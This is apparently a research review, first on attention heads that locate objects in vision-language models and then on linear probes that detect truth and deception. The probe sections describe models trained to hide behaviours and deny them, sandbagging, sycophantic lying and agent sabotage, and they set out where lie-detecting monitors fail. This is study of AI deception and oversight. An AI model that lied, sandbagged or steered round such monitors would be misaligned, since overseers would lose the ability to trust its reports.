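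### Visual retrieval heads

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, started with a task in which the model reads a phrase that picks out one object in a photograph, then writes the coordinates of a box around that object. They scored each attention head by how much it attends to the image tokens inside the correct box while the model writes its answer. They named the top 20, about 2% of the heads in each model, *visual retrieval heads* by analogy with the heads that retrieve text from long prompts.

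Setting the output of the 20 heads to zero in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered accuracy on RefCOCO from 86.2% to 7.5%, while doing the same to 20 random heads left it at 86.1%. Without the 20 heads, the model still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place. All 11 models that Park and colleagues tested depended heavily on such heads.

The same heads were then masked on seven benchmarks where the model answers questions instead of locating objects. These are the smallest and largest drops across four models, in percentage points. A negative number is an improvement.

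| Benchmark | Subject | Drop, visual retrieval heads | Drop, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAW | Attributes such as color | 18.2 to 25.5 | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| Spatial457 | Single objects in a scene | 27.0 to 41.3 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| SpatialRGPT | Sizes of objects | 9.4 to 27.9 | −3.4 to 4.6 |
| CV-Bench | Spatial reasoning | 11.7 to 21.8 | −2.5 to 3.2 |
| MMStar | General visual understanding | 10.4 to 20.3 | −0.3 to 1.5 |
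| CountBenchQA | Counting | 12.8 to 22.4 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| MathVista | Visual math | 9.8 to 23.5 | −2.9 to 0.2 |

The visual retrieval heads mattered more than random heads for every model on every benchmark. The effect was weakest for InternVL3.5-8B on object sizes (9.4 points) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual math (9.8 points). The object-size benchmark is noisy, with only 266 questions, and random heads shifted its scores by up to 4.6 points.

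All these drops are smaller than the 58 to 85 points that the same four models lost on RefCOCO. One reason is that a model can guess a multiple-choice answer but is unlikely to guess the right box. Some questions may also not require the model to find a particular object.

The effect also depends on how many heads are masked. With only five masked, accuracy on RefCOCO itself fell by about 7 points in three of the four models and by 43 points in InternVL3-8B. Park and colleagues describe the effect of masking five heads as weak or inconsistent.

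Park and colleagues conclude that the heads find whatever part of an image the text refers to. The results fit that conclusion, but all seven benchmarks require the image, so the same drops would appear if the heads were needed for any use of visual information. Comparing them with random heads can't rule this out, for the same reason that random heads were a weak comparison for the number sequence heads in Llama-2-7B. Ablating another set of heads that attend to images would be a stricter test. Park and colleagues did this on RefCOCO, where ablating the visual retrieval heads did more damage than ablating four other published sets, but they used random heads for the comparison on the question benchmarks.

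The heads' locations seem to come from the language model. Park and colleagues masked heads in a LLaVA-NeXT model at the positions identified in Magma-8B, which has the same language model but a different image encoder. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 5.8%. Gandikota and Bau had found little sign of gaze heads in a different version of LLaVA-NeXT. A model may therefore depend on a few heads to locate objects even if redirecting its attention doesn't reliably change what it describes.

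### Different criteria, different heads

Reasonable definitions of an image-related head can pick out very different heads. Gandikota and Bau compared theirs with two earlier ones in Qwen3-VL-8B. *Image heads* attend to the picture unusually strongly for their layer, and *localization heads* concentrate their attention on a small area. Gandikota and Bau selected heads by each criterion and redirected them in the same way:

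| Criterion | Success with 10 heads | Success with 100 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze score | 45.3% | 83.1% |
| Image heads | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Localization heads | 24.3% | 60.2% |

The top ten gaze heads included one of the top ten localization heads and none of the top ten image heads. Of the top 100 gaze heads, 43 were also among the top 100 image heads and 26 were among the top 100 localization heads, compared with about nine expected by chance. Only 13 heads were in all three top-100 sets.

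The shared heads may explain much of the other two sets' success, since redirecting just the top 50 gaze heads worked 63.2% of the time. But "the heads that attend to images" could refer to any of these sets, and a result for one set may not hold for another.

Park and colleagues also found that the effect of masking heads depends on how the heads are chosen. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking 20 heads lowered accuracy on RefCOCO to 20% when the heads were chosen by attention from the answer, but only to 51% when they were chosen by attention from the prompt. For text, QRHeads improved on the original retrieval heads partly because they were identified by attention from the question, so the best way to find such heads may depend on the task.

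Gaze heads and visual retrieval heads could well overlap. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 14 of the 20 visual retrieval heads are in layers 20 to 23, within the range that contains most gaze heads, but this doesn't show that they are the same heads.

### One task in words and in pictures

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits that three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters use for the same task when it is presented as text and as an image. In the counting task, for example, a model counted bananas in either a list of words or a picture of the objects. The other four tasks were arithmetic, naming the color of an object from its position, recalling facts about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene.

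The circuits consist of attention heads and MLP neurons, each at a particular position in the prompt. For each task and format, Nikankin and colleagues used attribution to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. They then split each circuit into three parts, covering the list or picture, the question, and the last token, where the model produces its answer.

To compare the two formats, they adjusted the overlap for chance:

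adjusted overlap = (overlap − overlap of random circuits) / (1 − overlap of random circuits)

They also swapped parts between the circuits. For example, they replaced the question part of the picture circuit with the one from the text circuit and measured whether the modified circuit still did the picture task.

| Part of the prompt | Adjusted overlap | Faithfulness after the swap |
|---|---|---|
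| List or picture | Close to 0 | No better than with random components |
| Question | 12% | Mostly kept |
| Last token | 38% | Mostly kept |

On average, the circuits for the list and the picture shared only 18% of their components. The parts that process the list or picture were not interchangeable, but the parts that process the question and produce the answer largely were, so different components seem to do similar work in those parts. A description of how a model uses the question may therefore carry over from words to pictures, while a description of how it reads the objects probably won't.

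The low overlap alone would have been weak evidence that the formats use different mechanisms, but the swaps are better evidence. Nikankin and colleagues compared the overlap with random circuits, not with repeated searches on the same format. Repeated searches can also find quite different circuits, as they did in Makou and colleagues' study, so the 38% overlap at the last token may not mean much separation.

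The difference in how the models read pictures also lowers their accuracy, which was usually worse with pictures than with text. Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens become more similar to the corresponding words in later layers, after the model has moved information from the image tokens to the question and answer. Multi-step factual recall has a similar problem.

Nikankin and colleagues therefore copied the image tokens' states from later layers back into earlier ones and ran the model again. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text. The same treatment usually helped text prompts less, so the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain. On factual recall, accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. They suggest that identifying a person or landmark may also require better processing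 at the question's tokens, even though that part of the circuit was interchangeable between pictures and text.

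## Truth and deception directions outside their training data

Researchers can also look for a property in a model's internal activity, such as whether a statement is true, without first finding the components that compute it. They usually use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on that activity. A probe for lies would take little compute to run and might catch lies that leave no sign in the text. But nobody can train it on every kind of lie, so its value as a monitor depends on how well it detects kinds it wasn't trained on.

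### How a probe gives a direction

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train a probe in three steps:

1. Give the model statements labeled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Save the residual stream at the final token of each statement, at one layer, and subtract the average over all the statements. Call the result h.
3. Fit a vector of weights, w, so that σ(w · h) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

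Here w · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The score depends only on how far h lies along w, so researchers call w a *truth direction*. A simpler method finds the direction by subtracting the average activity on false statements from the average on true ones.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A value near 0 means the probe consistently ranks false statements above true ones.

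In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and on a copy with random weights. The probes scored 1.0 on the original model and 0.50 to 0.58 on the copy, which suggests that probes can detect something the model has learned.

The other check, in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), compares published truth probes with a classifier that uses only the words. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, the word classifier got 50% of negated statements about Spanish translations right, and the probes got 96% and 99%. After training on "larger than" statements, the word classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, while the probe got 7% right in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B. The probe in the smaller model may have been relying on the wording.

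### Negated statements

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new plain statements. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. Probes from the middle layers transferred well.

A probe would reverse like this if it tracked whether the city and country belong together, which they do in a true plain statement but not in a true negated one.

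*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) sets out the calculation that separates the two properties:

t_A = average of true plain statements − average of false plain statements

t_N = average of true negated statements − average of false negated statements

The *general direction* is proportional to t_A + t_N, and the *polarity direction* to t_A − t_N. Suppose a model has only two dimensions, with t_A = (1, 3) and t_N = (1, −3). The general direction is then the first axis, and the polarity direction is the second. A probe along t_A scores true negated statements below false ones, because the dot product of t_A and t_N is negative: 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8. A probe that uses only the first axis ranks both kinds of statement correctly.

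In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more than the polarity direction.

This makes it harder to compare models at a single layer. Bao and colleagues tested whether probes transfer to negated statements on six topics. The probes failed on all six in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and they used only one layer per model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, that was layer 12 or 13, around where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Some of the difference between models may therefore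 come from how early the general direction becomes the stronger of the two.

One possible remedy is to train on negated statements too. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that this did not help some earlier probes, but in *Social Priors* (2026), a direction fitted to plain and negated statements in Qwen3-32B scored 1.0 on each kind.

Other changes to the statements still cause failures. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues' city probes worked on sentences that joined two facts with "and", but did much worse on statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" with a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

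Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts in the early and middle layers were almost at right angles to those found without the question. The question also improved some transfers. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic, which had transferred weakly to facts, averaged 0.96 with such a question in the prompt.

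### The dispute over a universal direction

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that each task has its own truth direction. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were right on seven datasets, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. Probes for three sets of factual questions transferred to each other, while those for biology and math mostly did not transfer. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Neither a probe trained on six of the datasets nor the best weighted sum of their six directions matched a probe trained on the seventh when tested on that seventh dataset.

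These labels measure something different from the truth of a statement. A model that gets a math problem wrong may have no internal sign of the mistake, so a probe may have to rely on signs of difficulty or confidence, which could well differ between tasks.

Bao and colleagues report better transfer from simple statements to questions in Llama-3.1-8B. When they kept only the trivia answers that a probe rated as probably true, about 80% of the total, accuracy rose from 55% to 64%, so more than a third of the remaining answers were still wrong.

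Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. They mostly failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model changes its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise.
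- **Inverted lying.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then breaks the user's expectation, so Ying and colleagues label it as the lie.

A probe trained on inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, partly because of how the inverted data is labeled. The "honest" examples in that data are false statements, so a probe that learned to recognize falsehood there would rank ordinary statements backward. With the labels switched, the AUROC would be about 0.72.

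A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that truth directions in models vary in generality, from some that work in every domain to others that work in only one.

How well a direction transfers can depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. Applying a probe trained on one kind to the other lowered AUROC by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B and by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. In both models, a probe trained on both kinds did at least as well as the separate probes.

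Training a model to be an assistant also seems to make probes transfer less well. Probes for definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

### Why a failed transfer doesn't settle the dispute

In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate a probe's training examples. The one found in training may mix a general direction with others that work only on that dataset. In the two-dimensional example, the probe trained on plain statements gave reversed labels on negated ones, even though the first axis worked for both. So a failed transfer shows that the probe didn't isolate a general direction, but one may still exist.

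Ying and colleagues support this argument by extracting both general and domain-specific directions. Their first general direction had an accuracy of 0.85 to 1.00 in every domain. After they removed the general directions from the model's activity, they still found directions that each worked well in one domain and performed near chance in the rest.

Low cosine similarity is also weak evidence for separate truths. Ying and colleagues' data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so two probes can differ greatly in dimensions that have almost no effect on their scores. They therefore weighted the comparison by how much the test data vary, using the covariance matrix Σ:

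weighted similarity = wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ × w_bᵀΣw_b)

This formula explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is less surprising given that the formula calculates the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes was trained for that domain and works almost perfectly there. The calculation also requires data from the new domain, so it can't predict whether a probe will fail on a kind of lie that nobody has examples of.

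Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe only on domains included in its training data, so it has a similar limitation. The probe might also be a sum of several domain-specific directions rather than one notion of truth, much as Rai and colleagues' circuit from mixed prompts combined parts of two separate circuits.

Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven of their datasets, and it performed only slightly worse than separate probes for each dataset. Performance dropped sharply when they left the target dataset out of training. A direction that works in every domain may therefore exist, but researchers may need examples from each domain to find it.

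### Universal and matched deception probes

Most deception probes learn from pairs of instructions rather than from true and false statements. The model gets the same factual sentence once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two cases apart.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varied these instructions in Gemma 2 9B. Some pairs named a specific kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of factual sentences explained 2.5%. These are the average scores on ten deception datasets:

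| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The comparison favors the matched probes because Natarajan and colleagues chose each one by its score on the dataset used to test it, but chose the single probe using 150 examples from three of the datasets. The gain of 0.108 is therefore an upper limit on what matching these probes could achieve.

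Two further tests suggest that part of the gain is real. In the first, a matched probe chosen on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The second used a dataset generated for each of 16 kinds of deception, so the right match was known in advance. The matched probe beat the standard one in 12 of the 16 cases, but was among the top three probes in only eight.

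Even the matched probes scored far below linear probes trained directly on each dataset, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

### Information that a probe misses

That gap could mean that the model's activity on new data lacks the information the original probe uses, or that the information is there but the probe points in the wrong direction. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to distinguish between these two explanations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

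One probe was trained on role-playing scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie, then tested on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm that it had not used inside information, 0.706 when the model had to report a trade based on inside information, and 0.606 on *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a task.

Yoo and Skapars then found the 100 *principal components* of the role-playing data, the directions along which the model's activity varied most. Using only these directions, they trained new probes on the three target datasets. The new probes scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. So those 100 directions contained the information needed to separate honest from deceptive answers, but the role-playing probe had weighted them badly.

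It had little data to learn from, with only 231 role-playing examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Choosing better components helped even when the weights weren't retrained on the target data. In the last row of this table, Yoo and Skapars used labeled target examples to choose the components but still learned the weights from role-playing. In the middle row, a language model chose 19 components by judging whether each seemed to reflect a general feature of deception or just a habit of wording.

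| Role-playing probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activity | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap on insider trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging, the behavior least like role-playing. The scores in the bottom row require labeled examples of the new behavior. A probe trained on a target dataset may also rely on quirks of that dataset, so its high score doesn't prove that the model represents deception as such.

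### What probes detect instead of lies

Perfect transfer can be misleading if the training and test data share a pattern. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have detected the template rather than the lies.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns in earlier probes. The researchers had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the first test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second, both true and false answers followed the character prompt.

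A third test set truth against following instructions. The model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, for example, and the choice was between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. These are the AUROC scores of five probes in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against instructions |
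|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes tended to rate an answer as true if it followed the instructions. This probably also explains why, in one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the standard probe flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson under orders to protect the company.

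Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe on examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is better evidence of transfer. Other unwanted patterns probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the instruction test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

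Wording can also cause these directions to fail outside their training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A standard deception probe scored 0.12 on these cases in Llama-3.3-70B. Directions built by having the model role-play honest and deceptive characters did better after the researchers added characters who falsely deny knowledge.

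But nearly all the lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, so checking whether the reply denies knowledge scores 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer", some honest and some not. The role-play directions did no better than random directions on these replies in Llama. Another direction, built by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, separated the honest replies from the dishonest ones in two of four models and narrowly in a third.

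### Monitoring unfamiliar behavior

The lies that matter most for safety may come from a model's training rather than its prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to have a hidden behavior and deny it. One, for example, treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. The models' written reasoning confirms that these denials are lies.

Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers. Two probes and a detector that uses the model's answers to follow-up questions had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt asked for. The scores fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65 on lies the models had been trained to tell. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favors it because they had selected models whose reasoning reveals the lie.

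Broader training data may help probes generalize a good deal better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 examples of varied falsehoods and tested them on sabotage by AI agents. In Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on another model, Kimi K3, did. In Kimi K3 itself, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.89, while two probes with more complex designs reached 0.98. Falsehood probes can therefore transfer to quite different behavior, but success on sabotage doesn't guarantee success on other kinds of deception.

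AUROC can also overstate how useful a monitor is, because a monitor in practice needs a threshold and must raise few false alarms. The direction in *Social Priors* had a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 fine-tuned models, but it caught only half of the cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, and all six detectors they tested this way caught less than half of the lies on every model. Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how an earlier study had set its threshold, which lowered the probe's detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

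A good test of a monitor excludes whole kinds of deception from the training data, not just individual examples, and measures how many lies the monitor catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. When behavior is unlike the training data, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence of honesty, and an alarm may mean only that the model is playing a role or disobeying an instruction. Cooney and colleagues think that lie detectors could still be useful alongside other checks but that current ones can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

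### Reading a property and causing behavior

A probe can read a property accurately even if the model never uses the information in that form. Researchers test whether a direction affects behavior by *steering* the model, which means adding the direction to its internal activity. Gandikota and Bau did this to make a model read comic panels in reverse. Bao and colleagues note that an earlier study found truth directions with strong causal effects, but they did not test their own directions for such effects.

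Ying and colleagues steered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 1,024 factual questions and measured the difference in log probability between the right answer and a wrong one. Their domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07, although it detected truth most broadly. Both effects are small, and a test made up of factual questions probably favors directions from factual datasets.

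*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a clearer example, in a model that always answered falsely when the prompt described a rival. One direction identified the truth perfectly, but adding it to the model's activity produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any of the four strengths in the main test. The largest strength was less than a tenth of the activity's typical size, so the addition may have been too weak.

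Even successful steering would not identify which parts of the model are responsible for the behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a direction that changes behavior and examines whether the sparse autoencoder features closest to it produce that change. A direction at one layer also doesn't show which attention heads and MLP blocks produced it, or which later ones respond to it. Finding those components takes patching and ablation, as it does for a circuit. A monitor can work without that knowledge as long as the direction keeps tracking lies, but a probe's accuracy on lies like those in its training data doesn't show whether the direction will track other lies.
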